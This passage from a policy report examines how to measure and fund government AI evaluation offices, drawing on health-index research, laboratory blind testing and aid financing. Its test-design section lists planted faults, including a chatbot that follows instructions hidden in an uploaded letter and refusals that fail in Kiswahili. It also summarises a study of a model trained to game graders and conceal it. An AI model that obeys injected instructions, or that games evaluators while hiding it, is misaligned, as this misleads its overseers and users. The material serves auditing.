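Higher scores are associated with better health outcomes. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) note in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* that earlier studies found fewer deaths from communicable diseases in ordinary years in countries with higher joint evaluation scores. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, compared changes over time in 191 countries, a stronger design than comparing countries at a single point in time. Boyd and colleagues summarise the result as showing that higher scores prevented a fall in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022.

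The detailed results of the Ledesma study are less encouraging for donors than its headline finding. The part of the index most strongly linked to deaths was the "risk environment" (r = −0.59), which covers matters such as inequality, infrastructure and how well the government works. It was also the only part whose link held up with all three sets of death estimates. The capacities that assistance programmes usually fund had much weaker correlations: −0.14 for laboratory systems, −0.12 for real-time surveillance and −0.11 for trained epidemiologists. An index built from public documents may measure laboratories badly, so these figures do not show that laboratories are useless, only that a country's score can reflect its government much more than the project a donor funded there.

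Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the scores on other grounds. They argue that the scores' designers wanted to find gaps, such as a country having no way to confirm an outbreak, and that filling a gap may be necessary but not sufficient for a good response. They add that countries cannot hold each other to account for having good political leaders, so it makes sense to score what they can hold each other to account for.

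This is a good defence of using the scores to list needed repairs, but donors care most about using them to show that people are safer. If a higher score does not predict fewer deaths, a rise from 2 to 3 is not evidence of that. The claim that a capacity is "necessary" also needs testing.

### Blind samples in medical laboratories

External quality assessment measures the performance of medical laboratories more directly. An organiser prepares samples with known contents, for example five tubes of blood of which two contain malaria parasites, and sends identical sets to many laboratories. Each laboratory tests its set and returns the results. The organiser marks these results, not the laboratory's manuals, by comparing them with the right answers and with other laboratories' results, and tells each laboratory where it went wrong.

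The method covers only the test itself. If a nurse labels the wrong tube or a doctor never reads the result, the laboratory can still get full marks. Staff also usually know which samples come from the organiser and can take special care with them.

In a study published in 1985, the US Centers for Disease Control sent disguised test samples through methadone clinics to 13 laboratories that tested patients for drugs. The laboratories missed cocaine in between 0 and 100 per cent of the samples that contained it. One laboratory reported methadone in 66 per cent of samples that had none. The investigators concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests.

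### Planting faults in an AI system

An AI office can take the same kind of test. The organiser builds a fictional system, complete with training data, documents, a contract and a working model, and plants faults in it. In a system that decides who gets a disability benefit, for instance:

- the training data leaves out everyone over 70
- the software reads some weekly incomes as monthly ones
- the vendor measured accuracy on the same cases it used for training
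- the chatbot that takes applications obeys instructions hidden in an uploaded letter
- the chatbot refuses to reveal other people's records in English but not in Kiswahili

The team has two weeks, with no outside help, to hand in a list of faults with evidence for each. A judge compares the list with the answer key.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to favour answers that automated graders overrate and not to admit doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. An office should therefore take this kind of test with the access it gets in its real work. If it does badly, the organiser can repeat the test with fuller access to find out whether the problem is the staff or the contracts that limit their access.

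### What a score of 14 out of 20 means

Suppose a team finds 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70 per cent. Another 20 faults of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different result, so the score is only an estimate of the share the team would find in the long run. With p for the share found, n for the number of faults and z = 1.96, a standard formula for a 95 per cent interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

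If a team finds 14 of 20 faults in a test, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its detection rate is 48 to 85 per cent, so the team may be finding only about half of all faults or most of them.

| Result | Share found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 42 of 60 | 70% | 57–80% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |

A test with 20 hidden faults can distinguish a weak team that finds 6 from a good one that finds 16, but it is less reliable for teams in the middle. If one team finds 70 per cent of faults on average and another finds 50 per cent, the better team will tie or lose about one time in eight. To detect that difference reliably, the organiser would need about 90 faults for each team, far more than anyone could hide in one system.

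The true uncertainty is even wider because the formula assumes that faults are independent. If five of the 20 faults involve missing groups of people, a team that thinks to look for one will probably find all five.

An office that takes a 20-fault test every year will have been tested on 60 faults after three years, which is enough for a useful estimate if its staff have not all changed. If ten offices take the same test, they also learn which faults are hard, and finding a fault that nine of the ten found is weak evidence of an office's skill. Reusing a few secret faults each year in a new setting helps show whether a rise in score from 14 to 17 came from better staff or easier faults. Nobody should publish a ranking of offices from these scores.

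### Counting false alarms

A team could find all 20 faults by reporting everything that looks odd, so the judge also has to count incorrect reports.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, of 20 | 14 | 16 |
| False alarms | 4 | 44 |
| Share of reports that are real | 78% | 27% |
| Ministry's time on false alarms, at a day each | 4 days | 44 days |

Team B found two more faults than Team A, but its ministry would spend two working months investigating problems that do not exist. After one or two such reports, officials would stop reading them, as guards at Y-12 ignored their motion detectors. Team A is more useful for most purchases, though Team B might still be the right choice for checking a system that sets drug doses, where a missed fault can kill someone.

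Some reports will be right even though they match nothing on the list of answers, because the people who built the fictional system made mistakes of their own. The judge has to look into each unmatched report before calling it a false alarm. It also helps to give teams an occasional system, or part of one, with no planted faults, just as some samples in a drug-testing scheme contain no drug, because a team that always finds something in them is guessing.

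This test is harder to hide than one that uses blood samples, because staff who receive a file from a company with no website and no other customers will guess what it is. The organiser could instead plant faults in a copy of a real product, with the vendor's agreement, and have a ministry send it to the office as if it were an ordinary purchase. Only the office's director and one ministry official would know. A test that staff expect is still worth having, but it measures their best performance rather than their usual performance.

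The cost is modest if offices share it. If an engineer needs six weeks to build the system, plant the faults and write the answer key, ten offices would each pay for three days of that work, plus the judge's time. An institute in one country could build the test for its neighbours one year and take a test built by one of them the next.

### AI readiness indexes

The AI scores that governments see most often do not measure performance in this way. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes a yearly Government AI Readiness Index covering nearly every country. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies and combines data on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology is closer to a health self-report, since a government works through a long questionnaire with a national team and an expert. Dozens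 of countries have done it.

These are reasonable guides to whether a country can adopt AI, and it is useful to know that a country scores low on electricity or broadband. But much like the Global Health Security Index, they rely on national statistics and documents. Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that such diagnoses assess countries and not the systems already in use. They make a similar point about ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Its certificates cover an organisation's processes and paperwork, so a certified company's product can still fail. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN panel's first report counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines and found that people rarely check whether they work.

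Nobody can yet compare the indexes with outcomes, because countries have no comparable counts of AI harms. Using today's incident registers for the comparison would probably repeat the mistake of 2020.

Having a body to govern AI does not show that a country assesses its AI systems. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026), a news report on the UN panel's November brief, gives OECD figures showing that 83 per cent of member countries have bodies responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before a system goes into use. At least 44 per cent therefore have such a body but no such requirement. OECD members are mostly rich, so poverty is not the main explanation. Countries that do require assessments may also be producing them as a formality, and neither figure shows how many assessments officials carried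 out or how often one stopped a system. An index that gave one point for having a body and another for requiring assessments would therefore measure a country's rules rather than its performance.

### A scorecard of work done

An office could report five things a year on a single page, starting with the counts it made as a baseline.

| What to record | Who can check it | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
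| AI systems the government bought or put into use, and how many of them somebody tested first | The procurement authority, from contracts | Leave systems off the list |
| Decisions that changed because of a test, and whether the change still held a year later | The ministry that made the decision | Count trivial changes |
| Planted faults found, with the interval, and false alarms | The organiser of the test | Get hold of the answers |
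| Of three past tests drawn at random, how many a colleague could repeat from the files | A visitor from another country's office | Tidy the files before the visit |
| Number of complaints, and the median number of days until a repair or a written refusal | The people who complained | Make complaining difficult |

Only the second line records an outcome, while the others mostly show whether one is likely. Tidying the files is a way of gaming the measure, but donors should be happy to encourage it.

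A first year's card might show 11 systems bought, 3 of them tested beforehand, and one decision changed. It might also show 14 of 20 faults found, with 4 false alarms. If the third year's card shows 16 systems bought and 9 tested, the share tested has risen from 27 to 56 per cent, and a visitor can confirm this from the contracts in a day. A rise in complaints should not count against the office, since people may only be reporting problems more often.

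The card leaves out laws, strategies, computers and people trained. If they are doing any good, the effect should show up in the work.

Averaging the five lines would be a mistake, because an office could make up for testing nothing by answering complaints quickly. An average also invites comparison between countries whose ministries buy very different things. Comparing an office with its own earlier years is fairer. A donor who insists on one figure should use the share of systems tested before use, provided that someone outside the office draws up the list of systems.

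## Paying for the work and ending outside funding

An evaluation office can score well on assessments for three years and still close in the fourth because its grant has ended. Donors mostly pay through projects, each with its own budget, managers and end date, usually three to five years away. This works for a purchase such as a server but poorly for an evaluation office, which has to pay salaries for as long as it exists.

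### How project money weakens an office

A ministry that cannot promise a post beyond the end of a grant has to hire on short contracts, and by the last year the best people are looking for other jobs. The money may also not arrive as planned. *Does fragmentation make aid unpredictable?* (Betteridge and Howes, 2014) summarises a study which found that aid becomes less predictable when relations between donors and recipients are more fragmented. The researchers suspected that donors spread their money thinly because they like to be visible in many countries.

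Donors who distrust a ministry's accounts often set up a separate unit to run their project. Suppose the unit pays $2,500 a month and the ministry pays $800. The ministry's best officials move to the unit, which files good reports while the ministry gets worse at its ordinary work. When the project ends, the officials rarely return to their $800 jobs. The next donor finds a weak ministry and a pool of experienced project staff, so that donor sets up a separate unit too.

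*Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients* (Knack and Rahman, 2007) explains why sensible donors keep hiring capable officials away from the civil service. In its model, a donor that hires such an official helps its own project but harms other projects that rely on the same civil service. A donor hires fewer officials if it has a large share of those other projects, because it bears much of the harm itself, or if it cares about other donors' success.

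An invented example makes the trade-off concrete. Say that hiring one official adds 100 to the donor's project and takes 150 from all the others together. Let s be the donor's share of those other projects and a the weight it gives to other donors' results, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as its own). It hires the official if

100 > 150 × ( s + a(1 − s) )

A donor that cares only about its own projects hires whenever its share of the projects is below two thirds. A donor with a fifth of the projects would choose not to hire only if a were above about 0.58. With five equal donors that each consider only their own projects, all five hire, and the country loses 50 every time.

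Knack and Rahman tested the model across aid-receiving countries with an index of bureaucratic quality for 1982 to 2001, and the results were consistent with it. The test is indirect, because it compares ratings of whole civil services and doesn't observe donors' hiring. Causation could also run the other way, since donors have more reason to work around a government that is already weak.

Later work narrows the finding. In *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness*, Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa compared several measures of fragmentation, which can give different results. For example, the chance that two random dollars of aid come from the same donor is 17 per cent if six donors give equal amounts, but 30 per cent if one of the six gives half and the others give a tenth each. They found no evidence that having more donors hurt recipients. Countries without a lead donor grew more slowly,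 but the lack of one did not harm their bureaucracies and it benefited school enrolment.

Harm was greater where the recipient's administration was already weak. Officials in Vietnam, but not in Burkina Faso, told the researchers that dealing with many donors had taught them to negotiate. A new AI office is closer to Burkina Faso's position, however strong the rest of its government is. It would do better with one lead donor, a single annual report that the other donors accept, and a pay scale that no donor exceeds.

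### What the 2025 aid cuts reached

On 20 January 2025 the United States froze its foreign aid for a 90-day review. It later ended most of its aid contracts and cut $60 billion in assistance, according to AM 590 The Answer's *US aid cuts are hurting Africa's ability to respond to disease outbreaks*. Many African laboratories depended on the American HIV programme, PEPFAR, which had spent about $120 billion since 2003. In some countries the programme gave only advice, but in others it hired staff, bought reagents and ran the information systems.

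The African Society for Laboratory Medicine's *The Impact of a Temporary Suspension of United States Government (USG) Funding* (2025) reports a survey of laboratory directors in 20 countries, taken within weeks of the freeze. PEPFAR funded 16 of the countries, and paid more than a quarter of the laboratory budget in ten of them and more than half in five. Eight directors expected to lose over half of their capacity. Ten thought they could keep services going for six months at most, and only two for more than a year. One country had finished a contingency plan, but it was unfunded.

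These were forecasts, made in the most frightening weeks by people with good reason to sound the alarm. Figures for what actually happened are less dramatic but still bad. According to a memo on eight countries cited in ASLM's *Building resilient diagnostics systems in a constrained fiscal environment*, HIV testing fell by 12 per cent, the number of new patients starting treatment by 9 per cent, and viral load tests, which check whether treatment is working, by 21 per cent.

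The gap between the two kinds of test fits what the directors had predicted. Clinics can do rapid HIV tests on the spot, but viral load samples usually travel to a central laboratory, and the directors most often expected sample transport to suffer (10 of 16). Equipment maintenance and quality control came next, with eight each. Fewer than half named the range of tests, staff numbers or supplies.

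Who had been paying probably explains much of this. When 18 countries assessed their own systems in September 2025, donors covered more than 90 per cent of the budgets for sample referral, equipment maintenance, quality control and laboratory information systems. On average, the countries expected to lose 40 per cent of the funding for these services. If donors pay 90 per cent of a service's budget and total funding falls by 40 per cent, the government has to raise its contribution from 10 to 50 per cent of the original budget to maintain the service, five times what it paid before. In South Africa, where the state funds most laboratory work, the directors' survey found little effect on services, though research and surveillance were exposed because outsiders paid for them.

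Disease surveillance suffered for similar reasons.

- **Tuberculosis:** in a rapid survey, 11 of 17 national programmes in Africa reported harm, including layoffs of key staff (The Union's *US funding cuts negatively impact TB care and prevention across Africa*).
- **Mpox:** testing and monitoring in the Democratic Republic of Congo had relied heavily on foreign aid, as The Independent's *Mpox testing gaps raise risk of cross-border spread* (2025) reported. Fighting in the east of the country also made testing harder, so the cuts explain only part of the trouble.
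- **Biosafety:** scientists described dangerous pathogens left unsecured in laboratories across Africa, and halted checks for Ebola and mpox at airports, to Mandavilli (2025), in *How foreign aid cuts are setting the stage for future outbreaks*.

Data on biosafety staff are scarce. Most countries in ASLM's first survey expected a long pause to drive laboratory staff away, but the survey did not separate biosafety officers from other laboratory staff.

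Some governments have since found replacements. They are adding priority tests to national health insurance, charging for some services, and trying to move samples by post and on vaccination rounds. Written plans were less useful. Thirteen of the 18 countries had a national list of essential tests, but only two were using it to decide what to protect.

An AI office's equivalents of sample transport include the second reader who checks the graders' marks, the engineer who keeps the test software running, and the paid accounts with model developers. A minister would notice the loss of the evaluators but might not hear about the loss of this support for a year, so a donor is likely to end up paying for all of it.

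### AI money by late 2026

The most detailed plan for paying for AI capacity is the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which Secretary-General Guterres sent to the General Assembly in July. It proposes a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1–3 billion, for countries with almost no AI capacity. The fund would bring a group of them to a basic level in two to four years and then close. That level consists of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and international cooperation. The list doesn't include testing, though the same people and computers could do it.

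The report describes competing funding promises, some of them announced without a clear source of money. Even if a $60 billion African fund announced in 2025 reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

Its ideas for raising money are less convincing. One is for technology companies to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion that way would take $6–30 trillion of transactions. The precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health body, since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take over twenty years. Passengers also had to pay the charge, whereas a company can stop donating at any time.

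Bonds are another option. Donors sign pledges for ten or twenty years, the World Bank sells bonds against them, and the money is available at once. In its first five years, this approach nearly doubled the budget of the vaccine alliance Gavi. But an evaluation office needs modest sums for a long time, and spending the pledges early would leave less for the years when offices usually fail.

*Objective 5.9*, the United Nations' tracker for the Assembly's request, marks the milestone of submitting the report as complete. In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that "our target is $3 billion" (UN News (2026)). In November the Bridgetown summit issued its appeal for investment, but the fund still had no agreed budget. Governments have agreed to a cheaper measure, a network for exchange and cooperation on AI capacity, according to South Asian Herald (2026).

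Most of the pledged money is philanthropic, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard list the main sums. The smallest entry below, a UN fund for digital projects, comes from the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026).

| Source | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion | A target |
| Current AI, launched at the 2025 Paris summit | $400 million | Opening sum; the target is $2.5 billion over five years |
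| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | $500 million | A pledge over five years |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | $200 million | Grants, model credits and technical support |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $73.5 million | Commitments to 144 organisations |
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund | $8.6 million | Commitments from its launch in 2023 to March 2026 |

Adding up the rows would be misleading, because they mix targets, pledges, cash and credits, and little of the money is for evaluation. The only UN fund listed that has received commitments has collected less in over two years than the average AI safety institute spends in one, and it also has to pay for digital identity systems, open-source software and city networks.

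China's offers are harder to price because they mostly consist of training, cooperation and models that anyone can download. In 2024 it promised ten courses for developing countries by the end of 2025, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. At the city's annual AI conference in July 2026, which President Xi Jinping attended, Guterres warned that AI could widen inequality without international cooperation (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). India and the Gulf states are expanding their offers too (Dhanani's *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (2026)), which gives poorer countries more choice. An evaluation office should welcome that, provided it tests every supplier's systems the same way, including those of the country that paid for its computers.

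### Eticas's condition for funders

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want to change the terms of existing funding. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide $350–600 million a year for AI in developing countries. The World Bank's environmental and social rules for borrowers, which shaped dam and road projects for a generation, do not mention AI.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard ask funders for five commitments:

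1. Require independent evaluation, scaled to the system's power over people, from design through to use, and pay for it from the project's own budget.
2. Evaluate what the system does to people, with local communities and experts as a check.
3. Put AI risk into the vetting and impact studies that funders already carry out.
4. Write publication into the contract before there are any findings to suppress.
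5. Pay for open test sets and tools that work with any company's model.

The fourth commitment has the best evidence. Eticas's audit of the Brazilian hospital software became public because its funder chose to publish it, while the more alarming audit of the child-welfare model was not published. Enforcement also matters. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that compliance with rules requiring free public access to research passed 80 per cent once funders tied grant payments to it. New York City ordered employers to publish yearly bias audits of hiring software, but fewer than 5 per cent of those covered did so. A development bank could hold back the last tenth of a loan until the evaluation is public.

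The main objection is that this puts outsiders' priorities ahead of the government's. Poorer states have resisted conditions on nuclear assistance for years, and a ministry that wants a crop-disease app may reasonably resent paying for a study that a foreign foundation or bank asked for. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves warn against "re-importing Northern terms under a new name", and want the regions where the systems run to have the capacity to evaluate them.

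Their own figures suggest this will not happen by itself. Britain alone had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, including 84 specialists. If every funder introduced the condition next year, those firms would win most contracts, and local evaluators would be left with minor work such as translating questionnaires. Governments could also borrow from lenders that set no such condition, which is easier now that more countries are offering AI.

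A narrower condition would answer much of the objection. The funder would require only that someone independent of the vendor evaluate any system that makes decisions about people, and that the results be published. The government would choose the evaluator and the questions, and a local body would have to do a growing share of the work, perhaps a quarter at first and most of it after five years. If 3 per cent of the $350–600 million went to evaluation, that would provide $10–18 million a year, enough to run 17 to 30 offices at $600,000 each.

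### Ways to pay for an office

The examples below are for an office of about eight people, six of them evaluators, that costs $600,000 a year.

| Way to pay | What it takes | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grants | A new application every three to five years | Quick to start | Ends on the donor's timetable |
| Endowment | $15 million, if the office spends 4 per cent a year | Hard for anyone to cut off | Large sum at the start; the state may never feel that it owns the office |
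| Fees from vendors | About $55,000 on each of 11 purchases a year | Grows with the work | Far too high for small contracts; the office may go easy on those who pay |
| Funder conditions | 3 per cent of $20 million of funded AI projects | Pays for tests as systems arrive | Misses systems that the state buys with its own money |
| Regional contributions | $60,000 from each of ten countries | Small states share specialists | Late payers; members may argue over whose tests come first |

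Endowments deserve more attention than they get. The United Nations counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. A $15 million endowment for each would cost $1.38 billion, less than half of the target for the Global Fund. Several countries could also share a regional endowment and jointly appoint its trustees, so that no single cabinet could take the money. But a government that has never paid for an office has little reason to defend it, and inflation can erode a badly invested fund within a decade.

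Fees work for some nuclear regulators because their licence holders are few and rich. They would not work for a state that buys eleven AI systems a year, some of which cost less than the fee. A modest charge on large contracts could still pay for part of the testing, if the money goes through the treasury so that vendors don't pay the testing office directly.

Another of the UN report's options is conditional debt relief, in which a creditor cancels a payment and the government spends the same amount at home on AI capacity. Many of these governments have heavy debts, and the arrangement puts money into the state's own budget, where salaries belong. But a government could meet the milestones the report suggests, such as setting up basic computing, training a given number of people or writing a national strategy, without testing any systems. The share of purchased systems tested before use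 would be a better condition for relief.

For most countries, a mix of funding sources makes sense. The state would pay salaries, funders would pay for tests of the systems they finance, and a regional body would hold the test sets and shared computing. Losing any one source of support would weaken the office but not close it.

### A handover over five years

Suppose a donor agrees to pay 90 per cent of the office's $600,000 in the first year and 20 percentage points less each year after that.

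| Year | Donor's share | Donor pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $540,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | 70% | $420,000 | $180,000 |
| 3 | 50% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 | 30% | $180,000 | $420,000 |
| 5 | 10% | $60,000 | $540,000 |
| Total | | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |

The two sides pay the same in total, but the state's annual bill rises ninefold in four years and then reaches $600,000 in year six. If costs also grow by 5 per cent a year, the state pays about $656,000 in year five and $1.72 million over the whole period. A finance ministry that looked only at the first line before approving the plan would be unprepared for these increases.

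The choice of which costs the state covers matters as much as the amount it pays. A plausible budget is $170,000 for the salaries and supplements of six evaluators and two support staff, $130,000 for graders and building tests, $120,000 for outside mentors, $80,000 for computing and model access, and $100,000 for rent, travel and legal advice. The state's $180,000 in year two would cover the whole payroll, so from then on nobody's job would depend on the donor. If the office no longer needs mentors by year five, it costs $480,000 and the state's 90 per cent is $432,000, a fifth less than planned.

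A donor that follows this schedule spends $1.5 million in each state. Doing the same in all 92 vulnerable states would cost $138 million, less than 5 per cent of the $3 billion target.

Five years may still be too short. The UN's two to four years certainly look optimistic, since most of the governments in the biosafety sample had no regular budget line for the work years after the project money ended. Some states may never be able to pay $600,000 a year, and there is a reasonable case for supporting them indefinitely, as the IAEA's pooled fund has done for decades. The main danger is relying on one donor. American help to Russia's nuclear sites had a negotiated end date and stopped early anyway, and the laboratories of 2025 had no handover date. If the donor withdrew at the end of year two, the state would have to pay $600,000 in year three instead of the $300,000 it had planned for. A reserve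 of $300,000, paid in at the start and held by a third party, would cover that year's gap and give the state time to find money for the next.

### Signs in the first two years that the handover will fail

By the time the state misses a large payment in year four, the best staff will have left. Small signs of trouble that a donor can check usually appear much earlier.

- The state's first $60,000 arrives late, or arrives as "contributions in kind" such as rooms the ministry already had. A government that cannot find $60,000 is unlikely to find $540,000.
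- Nobody from the finance ministry signed the agreement, or the government's three-year spending plan has no line for the $300,000 due in year three.
- At month 18 the evaluators still have project contracts that end with the grant, and the civil service has not created their posts. Creating a post can take longer than passing a budget.
- The donor's supplements have pushed pay so far above the ministry's scale that the state could not take over the contracts even if it wanted to.
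- The donor pays the whole bill for something dull, such as the test software or the second readers, and no official in the ministry knows what it costs.
- A second donor opens its own AI unit and hires two of the six evaluators.
- All the requests for tests come from the donor. If no ministry has asked for one by the end of year two, no minister will fight for the office in a budget round.

Any one of these warning signs is a reason for a frank conversation. If three or four appear, the donor should stop the schedule at the end of year two and shrink the office to what the state has shown it will pay for. That might be three evaluators inside the auditor general's department, at $150,000 a year, with tests of larger systems bought from a regional body. Extending the grant on the same terms is defensible when a drought or debt crisis has hit a government that had been paying on time. If the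 state has paid nothing, an extension only delays the point when it must fund the office, which will by then be more expensive.
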